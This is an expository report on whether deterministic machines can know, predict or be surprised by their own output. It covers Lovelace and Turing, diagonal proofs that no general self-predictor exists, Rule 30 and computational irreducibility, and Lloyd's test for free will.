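# Deterministic machines and whether a computer can be surprised by its own output

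## What a machine that follows a fixed procedure knows about its output

A deterministic machine does only what its program, starting state and input together determine. Digital computers are the usual example, since running the same program on the same input from the same state gives the same result. The question of whether such a machine can be ignorant of its own result, or surprised by it, spans several fields. Logicians study what a procedure can establish about itself. Philosophers of free will ask whether someone whose choice is already settled can still be choosing. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, test what those systems can report about answers they have not yet given.

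Writers on the subject mostly agree that a machine can be unaware of a result that its program already determines, but they disagree about what this implies for free choice. Some hold that a machine would feel free because it cannot predict itself. Others hold that a choice is open from the chooser's point of view. A third group holds that choosing is comparing options, which does not require unpredictability. A fourth holds that being ignorant of a settled choice does not make it free.

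### A small program and its result

The Collatz rule takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The following program starts at 27 and applies the rule repeatedly until it reaches 1, counting the steps and recording the highest number.

```
set n to 27, steps to 0, peak to 27
repeat until n is 1:
    if n is even, replace n by n / 2
    otherwise, replace n by 3n + 1
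    add 1 to steps
    if n is greater than peak, replace peak by n
print steps and peak
```

The program prints 111, the number of steps from 27 to 1, and 9,232, the highest number reached. Neither number appears in the program's code, and neither could be guessed from the neighbours of 27, since 26 reaches 1 in 10 steps and 28 in 18. From 27 the sequence goes up to 82, down to 41 and up to 124, and it continues to rise and fall until it reaches 9,232 on the seventy-seventh step. It then takes 34 more steps to reach 1. No step is random, and anyone can check the result by hand in an hour.

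Computers have applied the rule to every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, and all of them reach 1. Lagarias's overview *The 3x+1 Problem* (2021) describes the question of whether every number does so as unsolved and, for now, unapproachable. The overview also reports that for a random starting point, whether a later term is odd or even behaves like a coin toss. That result concerns a wider number system, the 2-adic integers, in which whole numbers make up a negligible share, so it proves nothing about 27. It does suggest why such a short rule can produce such irregular sequences.

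### Determined, represented, known

Before the run, the output of this program is *determined*, because the program, the starting state and the input allow only one result. It is not yet *represented*, because the machine's memory contains no statement of the result that the machine could use, and so it is not *known* either. A machine knows its output, in a thin sense, when it has a correct representation of that output, reached it by a reliable method, and can use it for other work, such as answering a question or planning a next step.

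A machine can store the right answer before it represents that number as the answer. From the seventy-seventh step onwards, the memory cell called "peak" contains 9,232, which is correct. But nothing in the machine marks that number as final until the run ends, because nothing in memory rules out a higher one. When the program prints its result and stops, the machine has represented 9,232 as the peak, but it makes no further use of the result, and it is more natural to say that the person reading the screen knows the answer.

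It is more useful to say that a machine represents a result only in a narrow sense, which excludes results that its program and input merely entail, because this sense distinguishes some deterministic machines from others. If entailment counted as implicit representation, the program and the number 27 would already represent 111. But every deterministic machine would then represent its entire future, and "represented" would add nothing to "determined".

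At the other extreme is an imaginary machine that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy described in 1956. Jack Copeland (2004) discusses it in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper. The machine contains a dictionary of replies to every possible input, including the history of the conversation. The dictionary would be astronomically large but finite. Every reply is in memory before anyone asks the question, so here representation does come before output. Copeland presumes that such a machine does not think, and it is doubtful that it knows what it will reply either, since it only finds a stored reply and sends it.

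### Lovelace's note and Turing's answer

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers, writing that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and could follow a mathematical analysis, but could not anticipate any mathematical truth.

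Lovelace denied that the engine had initiative, but she accepted that its output could be determined and still be unknown to everyone beforehand, including the operator. At the end of Note F she had pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had published competing values for about 295 coefficients, of which fourteen differed even in sign and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly, and she expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation. She also imagined people inventing arbitrary laws and using the engine to deduce results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she considered this little more than "philosophical amusement".

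Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. He first restated it as the claim that a machine never does anything really new, and then as a version he thought better, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines surprised him very often, because he calculated what to expect in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and find that the experiment came out differently. A critic might answer that such a surprise comes from a creative act in Turing's mind and reflects no credit on the machine. Turing replied that being surprised takes as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book.

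Turing attributed the view that machines cannot surprise anyone to the assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, it has all the consequences of that fact. He called this a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. He said the assumption is often useful but false, and that it leads people to see no value in merely working out consequences from data and general principles, which is all that the Collatz program does.

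The argument holds even if the machine is fully deterministic. Turing described a wheel that makes a third of a turn each second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one of its three positions. A table of a few entries is enough to predict everything it does. The Manchester computer of 1950 was the same kind of machine, but with about 2 to the power of 165,000 possible states. Turing had set up a program on it, using only a thousand units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. His challenge was to people who see only the replies. Someone who had the program could compute them, but it is a separate question whether that person, or the machine itself, could do so without going through the program's own steps.

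Turing returned to Lovelace's argument in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He granted that a machine can only do what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But the people who give the orders do not need to know the consequences, just as a gardener does not need to understand germination. If a program led to something interesting that its writers had not expected, he was inclined to say that the machine had "originated something".

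### Free will, dice and the digits of pi

Some early computers had an instruction for throwing a die, or for an equivalent electronic process, and storing the result. Turing noted in 1950 that people sometimes described such a machine as having free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. An observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine whose choices depend on the digits of pi gives a similar effect. Suppose a machine turns left on an odd digit and right on an even one. The decimals of pi begin 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, so the machine goes left, right, left, left, left, right, right, left. An observer who does not know the rule sees no order in these turns, although the rule determines every turn in advance.

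In the 1951 talk he said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined". He suggested that the human feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that people may really have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it. In the second case, a machine that imitates them, however well, is a sham. He did not know how anyone could decide between the two. Either way, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will, and he suggested that a roulette wheel or a supply of radium could give it that appearance. He added that neither was necessary, since it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who does not know its construction.

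The controversy he was referring to has a standard vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal determinism defines determinism as the claim that the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes how they go from then on. The encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. Incompatibilism is the thesis that determinism, if true, would rule out free will. *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), also from the encyclopedia, words this thesis as a conditional, so an incompatibilist need not believe that determinism is true. The same entry notes, but does not adopt, many recent authors' use of both names for claims about moral responsibility. In this report, both names refer to claims about free will.

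Determinism is a thesis about the whole world, but a machine can be deterministic without it. Turing observed that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps from one definite state to the next, because everything moves continuously, but many machines come close enough that the difference does not matter. A computer can therefore run as a deterministic machine even if physics at bottom is not deterministic. Compatibilists, who hold that determination and free will do not conflict, also have an answer to Turing's puzzle that he did not list. On their view, a person can have real free will and be as completely determined as the computer.

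### Whether surprising someone is originating something

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing answered a claim Lovelace never made, since her notes do not mention surprise. Surprise is neither sufficient nor necessary for originality, because a rainbow may surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may surprise nobody who knows the friend. Delacroix adds that originating something means producing work that has a future, which requires an effort to interpret what an audience already expects and to challenge it while remaining intelligible.

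Delacroix also separates trivial surprises, which come from people's limited ability to store and process data, from surprises that make people revise their understanding. Turing's surprises from misjudging voltages are trivial. The Go program AlphaGo's "Move 37" astonished expert players, and that surprise was not trivial because it made them rethink strategic assumptions they had widely shared. Even so, Delacroix denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The move was one of a vast number that the rules allow, and it was the experts who saw it as a challenge to their assumptions.

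Delacroix's verdict on AlphaGo depends on a demanding account of originality, and someone who accepts Turing's looser one will credit the program with more. On either account, an onlooker's failure to anticipate an output is a fact about the onlooker. This weakens Turing's use of surprise as a reply to Lovelace, but not his point that a mind can have a fact without seeing all its consequences. The surprises Delacroix calls trivial arise wherever a mind or a machine has not yet worked something out, so they are the important ones for the question of what a machine knows.

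### Four senses in which a machine might be surprised by its own output

Delacroix ends by reversing Turing's question and asking whether people can surprise computers. A further question is whether a computer can be surprised by itself. That phrase has at least four meanings, which place very different demands on the machine. Some require a self-model, which is the machine's internal representation of itself, such as its program, its state or what it is about to do.

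In the weakest sense, a machine is surprised by its output if it had no representation of the result beforehand. The Collatz program meets this condition, and so does a pocket calculator each time it adds two numbers. Surprise in this sense requires neither a self-model nor consciousness, and most people would call it ignorance rather than surprise.

A machine may instead have expected a different result. Suppose a programmer adds two lines to the Collatz program. The first runs before the calculation and stores a guess of 10 steps for 27, based on its neighbour 26. The second runs afterwards and raises a flag if the guess differs from the count. The machine now holds a wrong prediction and registers the error, much as Turing did with his voltages, and it needs no consciousness to do this. Whether it needs a self-model depends on what the prediction is about. A guess about the number 27 is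 arithmetic, and the machine could compare it just as well with another computer's answer. To be surprised by an output *as its own*, the machine must predict what it itself is about to print, which requires at least a slight self-model. Turing saw no obstacle to this in principle. He wrote that a machine can be its own subject matter, for instance when people use it to predict the effect of changes in its own structure.

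In the next sense, the machine assigns probabilities to possible results instead of making a single guess, and the lower the probability it gave the actual result, the more surprised it is. The usual measure is surprisal, the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability, expressed in bits. If the program gives equal probability to each of the 128 step counts from 0 to 127, the count of 111 has a surprisal of 7 bits, although the machine did not expect any particular count. If a machine gives one result a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, it expects the first, but the second has a surprisal of only about 1.3 bits. Low probability and mistaken expectation can thus occur separately. This sense otherwise requires the same things of the machine as the previous one, and the machine needs a self-model only if the probabilities concern its own future output. It is less obvious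 how a machine can coherently give a probability below 1 to something that its own program already entails.

Delacroix contrasts surprisal with Bayesian surprise, which measures how much new data change a system's beliefs about its model of the world. The result in the example has a surprisal of 7 bits, but it need not change any other belief. If the program had assumed that neighbouring numbers take similar numbers of steps, however, the result for 27 would count heavily against that assumption, and the Bayesian surprise would be large.

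Finally, a machine might feel surprise, which by definition requires consciousness. Feeling surprise does not always require much of a self-model, because an animal startled by a loud noise need not be thinking about itself. But to feel surprised by an output and recognize it as its own, a machine would need both consciousness and a self-model. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whose 1949 lecture Turing quoted, would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that people do not hold one another to such a standard. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone had to solve the mystery before asking what machines can do. An engineer can likewise look for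 a prediction in a machine's memory and compare it with the output without settling whether the machine feels anything when the two differ.

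## Whether a machine can work out its output without running its procedure

A machine can always find its result by running its procedure to the end. To get the result sooner, it needs another method. One candidate is a general predictor, a program that takes the text of any program, including the machine's own, and returns what that program will print. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no such predictor can exist. Another candidate is a shortcut for the machine's particular procedure. Some procedures have a shortcut, but for many others nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

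### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

The proof takes any supposed predictor and builds a program that it gets wrong. This program has to run the predictor on its own text, so it first needs that text. It can't store a full copy of itself alongside its other instructions, because it would then be longer than itself, but it can generate the text when it runs. By the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, whatever a program can do with a text, some program can do with its own text. These two lines of Python, for example, print themselves exactly.

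```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap, and the second prints the template with a copy of itself in the gap. A longer program can rebuild its own text the same way and pass it to another routine instead of printing it. A machine can therefore have a complete description of itself, so if it cannot predict itself, there must be another reason.

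Suppose someone has written a routine, PREDICT, that takes the text of any program. It returns "yes" if the program will print "yes", "no" if the program will print "no", and "neither" in every other case, such as when the program runs forever. PREDICT always finishes, and its answer is always right. A programmer could then write the following contrary program.

```
set me to the full text of this program
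set forecast to PREDICT(me)
if forecast is "yes", print "no"
otherwise, print "yes"
```

The program prints "no" if PREDICT returns "yes", and "yes" if PREDICT returns "no" or "neither". Every possible forecast is therefore false, so no routine can always be right. A real routine might avoid the error by never returning anything for this text, but then it fails to predict the output.

The contrary program is as deterministic as the Collatz program, and its output is not mysterious. For example, if PREDICT is replaced with a real, fallible routine that returns "no" for every text, the program prints "yes", as anyone who reads the two texts can see. A different predictor may well forecast this program correctly, but it fails to predict the contrary program built from itself.

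In *Uncomputability and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) construct an agent that reacts to predictions about itself, and they do so without the recursion theorem. The agent takes a number as input, runs the predictor to find what the program with that number would output when given the same number, and then outputs the opposite. Every program has a number, so the agent can be given its own. Any prediction would then be wrong, so Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that the predictor must run forever on that case.

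### The diagonal

The same proof can be written as a table, from which the diagonal argument gets its name. Each possible program has a number (1, 2, 3 and so on) and takes a number as its input. The entries below are invented.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Program 2 | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Program 3 | yes | yes | **runs forever** | yes |
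| Program 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Contrary row | no | yes | yes | yes |

The bold entries show what each program does when given its own number. The bottom row changes each "yes" to "no" and anything else to "yes". It therefore differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on, so no program in the list produces it. But if there were a general predictor, a program could use it to produce the bottom row. Given the number n, the program would predict what program n does with input n and print the opposite. The list contains all programs, so this one would have to be in it. That is a contradiction, so there is no general predictor.

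The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this argument to what he calls deciders. A decider takes in the information needed for a decision, processes it and produces the decision, so even a thermostat counts. Lloyd models deciders as Turing machines, idealized computers with unlimited memory, that answer yes-or-no questions. He considers the function that gives decider d's answer to question k, or F for "fail" if d never answers. By the diagonal argument, no program can compute this function for every d and k.

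### Deciding by a deadline

A sceptic could object that all this depends on programs that may run forever, whereas real machines have to answer at some point. Lloyd takes the objection seriously and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that uncomputability often matters less in practice than the number of steps a task takes. Lloyd therefore sets a deadline of T steps and counts a failure to answer by then as "no", just as a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight.

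A general predictor does exist if there is a deadline of T steps. It runs the decider for T steps and reports what happened. A theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 shows that no predictor can always finish sooner. Suppose the deadline is 1,000 steps and a predictor always returns its forecast within 900. A program can obtain its own text, run the predictor on it, reverse the forecast and print the result. If everything besides running the predictor takes fewer than 100 steps, the program finishes in time and the forecast is false. A predictor that is always right must therefore take more than 900 steps on this program.

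A predictor that takes more than 1,000 steps avoids this problem. The contrary program is still waiting for the forecast when the deadline passes, and its lack of output counts as "no". The predictor can then correctly return "no".

In Lloyd's general version, T grows with the combined length of the decider's description and the question. He defines a function g that reverses the diagonal of the table of timed decisions. If a predictor could fill in the whole table within the time limit, he argues, g could be computed within that limit too, and g would have a row in the table that contradicts its own definition. He concludes that any general method for predicting what deciders do within T steps must sometimes take longer than T. His sketch leaves out the few extra steps needed to copy the input and reverse the answer, which exact versions of the theorem allow for. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011),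 in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, quote an exact version, which implies that some functions take on the order of n² log² n steps and cannot be computed in n².

Constant factors do not count in such theorems. Zwirn and Delahaye also quote a result showing that any Turing machine can be rebuilt to run, for example, a hundred times faster, apart from about n steps to read an input of length n. The rebuilt machine does the same work but does more of it in each step. A real shortcut has to gain more than a constant factor as the inputs grow.

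### Lloyd's four results

Lloyd sums up what he has proved in four statements.

- No general technique determines whether a decider will come to a decision at all.
- If deciders have a time limit, any general technique for determining their decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider does.
- A computationally universal decider, which can simulate any other machine and also itself, cannot answer every question about its own future behaviour.
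- A universal decider with a time limit takes longer to simulate its decision-making than to go through it.

The results hold for deterministic deciders and for those that use random numbers or quantum mechanics. Allowing mistakes does not help much either. Lloyd adds that any given method must still fail on some fraction of cases, although better methods can reduce that fraction.

The proof of the fourth statement supports only a weaker one, that no *general* method of self-simulation always keeps up with the decider. Lloyd takes the table of answers that timed universal deciders give to questions about their own decisions and shows by a diagonal argument that no method can compute all those answers within the limit. This does not mean that every decider is always slower at simulating itself. If a decider counts to a million before it answers "yes" to any question, a routine inside it that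 inspects its text could detect that the counting makes no difference and arrive at "yes" in far fewer steps.

### Two rules and their patterns

A programmer has to write a contrary program deliberately. The Collatz program started from 27 doesn't run a predictor or reverse a forecast, yet nobody knows how to get its 111 steps without going through something like them. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many simple systems have no shortcut to their later states, a property he called *computational irreducibility*. His favourite examples are elementary cellular automata.

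An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Each cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so there are 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Under Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is white becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black, and a cell whose left neighbour is black becomes black if it and its right neighbour are both white. The first five rows from a single black cell look like this.

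```
 Rule 90          Rule 30

    #                #
   #.#              ###
  #...#            ##..#
 #.#.#.#          ##.####
#.......#        ##..#...#
```

The two rules are equally easy to run, but only Rule 90 has a known formula for its cells. If the starting row is row 0 and positions are counted from the centre, with negative numbers to the left, the cell at position x in row t is black exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2) is odd. This coefficient is the number of ways to choose (t + x)/2 things from t, and an entry in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. The formula works because a sum of two numbers is odd exactly when one of them is odd and the other is even, just as Rule 90 makes a cell black exactly when one of the two cells diagonally above it is black and the other is white.

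The coefficients soon become enormous, but finding out whether one is odd doesn't require calculating it. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is in a place where t also has a 1. For example, the cell in row 1,000 that is 40 places to the right of the centre has k = 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000. Both 1s in 520 match 1s in 1,000, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 521, or 1000001001, whose last 1 has no match, so the cell is white. Each answer takes ten digit comparisons, whereas running the rule to row 1,000 takes about a million cell updates.

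No such formula is known for Rule 30. The rule makes a cell black when p + q + r + qr is odd, where p, q and r are the left, middle and right cells in the row above, with black as 1 and white as 0. Wolfram (2019) observes in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that dropping the qr term gives Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. For instance, in the column next to the centre of Rule 150, the colour in row n depends only on whether n in binary ends in an even or an odd number of zeros.

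*Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) derives an exact formula for the pattern of Rule 22, which also contains a product of cells but treats left and right alike. The multiplication of q and r alone may therefore not be enough to explain why no such formula is known for Rule 30. Whether a similar formula is possible for Rule 30, which is asymmetric, remains open.

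### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered 30,000 dollars in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of the pattern that Rule 30 produces from one black cell. The column begins black, black, white, black, black. He asked whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. The first billion cells include 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white, and show no repeating cycle. Wolfram also tried neural networks and various statistical tests on the column and found nothing that helped predict it.

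Papers from September 2026 still treat the questions as open. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column settles permanently on one colour. The proof does not rule out any longer repeating cycle, including a simple alternation of black and white.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) addresses shortcuts more directly, by studying devices with a fixed number of internal states that read the binary digits of n from the right and then give the colour of the nth cell. A very small device can do this for the Rule 150 column described above. The first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column show that a device for that column would need at least 8,191 states. This result rules out smaller devices of this type, but no other kind of shortcut.

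The third prize question is the one about irreducibility. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates to reach the nth cell. Wolfram does not doubt that someone could improve on that, but he suspects that nobody can get below the order of n. Even if he is right, a method that took about n operations would still be a shortcut, since it would reach the billionth cell in about a billion operations instead of a billion billion.

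A proof that no shortcut exists has to cover every possible program, whereas a single example is enough to show that one does. Wolfram notes that mathematicians have very few proofs that no shortcut exists. Most of these are weak and rely on counting information. For example, a program needs about log n steps just to read the digits of n.

### Defining irreducibility

Wolfram's informal idea is that the only way to reach step n is to go through every earlier step. Zwirn and Delahaye object that, taken literally, this is too strict. A program might compute every row of an automaton with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never produce the automaton's own earlier rows, but it wouldn't be a shortcut. They also reject a definition based only on speed, because it leaves out the idea that any successful method must follow nearly the same path. Their own definition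 applies to any function f on the whole numbers, such as the one that gives row n of an automaton, and it has three parts.

1. Take the fastest machine that reaches f(n) by writing out f(1), f(2) and so on in order. Call its running time T(n).
2. Another machine *approximates* this enumeration if it writes out a series of intermediate results in order, and a single converter can turn each one into the corresponding value of f. The conversion must take a negligible time compared with T(n)/n, the average time per value.
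3. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n approximates the enumeration.

From this they prove that if f is irreducible, no machine can compute it faster than the enumeration does, apart from a constant factor. Suppose some machine were much faster. By definition it would write out intermediate results, and running the converter on each one as it appeared would enumerate all the values of f. The conversions would add only a negligible part of T(n), so the combined machine would be faster than the fastest enumeration, which is impossible.

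Rule 90 fails the test because the binomial formula gives row n without any of the earlier rows. Zwirn and Delahaye say that writing out that row directly takes on the order of n steps, while simulation takes on the order of n². They offer Rule 30 only as a candidate for irreducibility, along with Rule 110, the nth prime number and the decimal form of 2 to the power of n. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) concedes that a rigorous proof for such candidates is out of reach, and that no one has yet proved that any computationally irreducible function exists.

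Some limits on speed are still proven. The theorem about n² log² n steps guarantees that there are functions no program can compute much faster than a certain rate. But no one has proved such a limit for the simple processes that people study, or proved that every way of getting the answer must resemble the original process.

Whether a machine can skip steps also depends on how its output is represented. The decimal digits of 2 to the power of n look irregular, but in binary the number is a 1 followed by n zeros, which a program can write down directly. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that the definition involves many choices of detail and that it is unclear how many functions satisfy it.

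### A shortcut into the digits of pi

Failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists, as the history of pi shows. Wolfram writes that until the 1990s people assumed that computing the nth digit of pi required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip the earlier digits, using a formula that gives pi as an infinite sum. He published it with David Bailey and Peter Borwein in 1997.

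```
pi = sum of (1/16^k) × [ 4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6) ]
```

The method works because of the powers of 16 in the sum. In hexadecimal notation, which has sixteen digits instead of ten, multiplying pi by 16 to the power of n moves the point n places to the right. The digits after the point then start from position n + 1, and everything before the point can be discarded. In each of the early terms of the sum, a power of 16 is divided by a small number such as 8k + 1, and only the remainder affects the digits after the point. A program can find that remainder by repeated squaring without writing out the full power, so it works with small numbers throughout and never calculates the first n digits. In rare cases rounding can leave a digit in doubt, and the program then has to repeat the calculation with more precision.

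The formula removes the need to go through the earlier digits, but it doesn't save much work. About n terms affect the digits after position n, and Wolfram notes that the effort is still at least on the order of n. Irreducibility therefore has two separate parts, since a process may allow a route that skips all its earlier results and still offer no great saving in steps. For centuries nobody had a reason to expect such a route for pi, and nobody can currently exclude one for Rule 30.

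### What the theorems leave open

The diagonal theorems apply to methods that must work for every program, not to each machine on each input. A program that stores the sentence "I will print yes" and then prints "yes" has predicted itself correctly without contradicting any theorem. Lloyd writes that some decisions must be unpredictable, but not all, and that there is no general way to tell beforehand which are which. Similarly, Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-term behaviour have no general method of solution. But Wolfram points out that how hard it is to predict what follows from a particular starting row cannot be inferred from universality.

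Irreducibility has a similar limit, since it concerns a function on infinitely many inputs. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for any single result, there is a very fast program that just prints it. For the Collatz results for 27, that program prints 111 and 9,232. But somebody has to find those numbers before writing the program, so it does not help a machine that does not have them yet.

The unlimited memory of Turing machines also matters, because a deterministic machine with a finite number of states and no new input must either stop or return to an earlier state within as many steps as it has states. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle forever, so anyone with enough time can determine whether it will halt. For the Manchester computer, with its 2 to the power of 165,000 states, this could take a number of steps 49,670 digits long. The check also needs memory for a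 copy of the machine's state and a counter of about the same size, so the machine could not check itself this way. The check is practical for small machines, and Lloyd himself says that a more capable system can fully predict a thermostat.

Sometimes a coarse prediction is enough. Krumm and Müller give the example of gas planets, whose orbits astronomers can approximate with Kepler's laws without tracking the molecules inside. Rule 30 also has predictable features. Row n is always 2n + 1 cells wide from one black edge to the other, and there is good evidence, though no proof, that about half of the next million cells in the centre column will be black. That estimate doesn't show whether the next cell is black. Similarly, a machine might predict that its answer will be a number below a thousand, or a refusal, without predicting which number or how the refusal will be worded.

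The theorems concern the number of steps in a computation, and a faster machine does each step in less time. A modern computer can run an old machine's program, going through every step, and still finish long before the old machine does. So a faster outsider can know in advance what a slower machine will output, even if the slower machine has no shortcut to its own result. This is true even of a contrary program, as long as it consults its own built-in predictor and not the outsider. The philosophical puzzle about telling a chooser what they are predicted to choose arises when the outsider's forecast becomes part of the program's input.

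An outsider may be able to predict a decision without simulating anything. Lloyd recalls that when he and his wife had lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, he always studied the menu at length and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew all along what he would order, even though she had no general method for predicting deciders.

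### Must a machine that claims to predict itself be lying?

These limits bear on the test at the end of Lloyd's paper, which a machine can use to check whether it is likely to believe that it has free will. The last question is whether the machine can predict its own decisions beforehand. Lloyd claims that a machine is lying if it answers yes after confirming that it is a decider, that it reasons in a way a computer could simulate, and that it can at least partially simulate itself and others.

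If the question means whether the machine has a method that correctly predicts *every* decision it could face, his third result supports him. No universal decider has such a method, so "yes" is false. That answer is not necessarily a lie, because a machine with a poor model of itself could give it by mistake.

But the answer may be yes if the question is only about some decisions, or about those the machine is likely to face. Suppose a universal decider has a fixed rule that it never deletes a file without a backup copy. If asked whether it will delete a file that has no backup, it can look up the rule and correctly predict that it will refuse, without its usual deliberation. It can still simulate any machine, including itself, and there are still questions about its own future that it cannot answer. Lloyd's remark that some decisions are predictable already allows for this.

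A machine can also predict its output without a shortcut by running its procedure privately, storing the result and stating what it will print before printing it. This is self-prediction in the ordinary sense, provided the procedure halts and does not react to the stored result. Lloyd could fairly reply that the machine has already gone through its whole decision process, so it has predicted only the announcement and not the decision. On that reading, "beforehand" means before the process has run, or with less work than the process takes. His theorems then rule out a general method for such prediction, but they do not make every machine's "yes" answer false.

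## The view that a machine feels free because it cannot predict itself

People making a decision usually feel that more than one option is open to them, even if they believe that everything has a cause. Lloyd cites cross-cultural surveys in which most people believed both that the world is mechanistic and that they and others have free will. Samuel Johnson described the same conflict in the eighteenth century: "All theory is against the freedom of will; all experience for it." Lloyd considers it rational to hold both beliefs, because the limits on self-prediction would make people feel free even in a deterministic world.

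The argument starts with someone who is comparing options and does not yet know which she will choose. She has no general way to find out that takes less work than making the comparison, so she normally won't know until she has finished. Until then, nothing she knows rules out any option, so they all look available, and she can easily move from "I can't tell which it will be" to "nothing has settled which it will be". In a deterministic world that inference is mistaken, but introspection won't correct it, because her mind does not yet represent which option she will choose.

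This view explains why the feeling of freedom ends when the decision is made, since the ignorance ends then too. It also explains why convinced determinists still have the feeling, since knowing that the result is settled does not tell them what it is. The view does not require randomness. Epicurus proposed that atoms occasionally swerve at random, partly to preserve free will, and in the 1920s the physicist Arthur Eddington hoped that quantum mechanics would preserve it too. But if a coin flip settles the choice, the person has not made it, and the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that a free decision is not a random one. The view still holds when others can predict the decision. Lloyd notes that if a neuroscientist reads a person's brain signals and knows the decision first, the person still does not know it.

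### Wolfram on the apparent freedom of the will

Wolfram offers a related explanation in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). The components of a brain presumably follow definite laws, he argues, but their overall behaviour is probably an irreducible computation, which he calls the "ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will". He gives the example of a cellular automaton whose pattern is so complicated that an onlooker might say it decides what to do. Each cell follows a fixed rule and has no freedom, and Wolfram thinks the same is probably true of each nerve cell.

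Wolfram strongly suspects that brains are irreducible, but nobody has proved irreducibility even for Rule 30. His explanation is mainly about onlookers. He writes that in practice people regard a system as free mainly because they cannot readily predict it, and that if they could, this would show that its behaviour was determined and therefore not free. That may explain why people attribute freedom to a system, but an unpredictable system need not regard itself as free. Rule 30 cannot, because it has no self-model. *Computational Irreducibility and the Phenomenology of Free Will*, a preprint, extends the idea to the chooser's own experience and proposes that the feeling of having open alternatives corresponds to irreducibility in human decision-making.

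### Lloyd's test, question by question

Lloyd's test is for the decider, not for an onlooker. A person or machine answers four yes-or-no questions about itself.

- *Am I a decider?* Even a thermostat is one.
- *Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning?* The answer is yes if a computer could in principle simulate the process. Lloyd includes human thought, because a computer can simulate the known laws of physics and therefore, in principle, a brain.
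- *Can I model and simulate my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partially?*
- *Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?*

According to Lloyd, anyone who truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that they have free will. He applies the questions to his own examples as follows.

| | Decider | Recursive reasoning | Models itself | Predicts its decisions |
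|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | yes, as the question is worded | no | no |
| Operating system | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Diner at Josie's | yes | yes | yes | no |

The thermostat has two internal states, "too cold" and "OK". Lloyd says it lacks *fully* recursive reasoning, which is the ability to carry out any computation, and is too limited to model itself. It cannot predict its decisions either, because it is too simple to do anything except behave. So even for Lloyd, failing to predict oneself is not enough to produce a sense of freedom. The decider must also be able to represent itself, which the thermostat cannot do.

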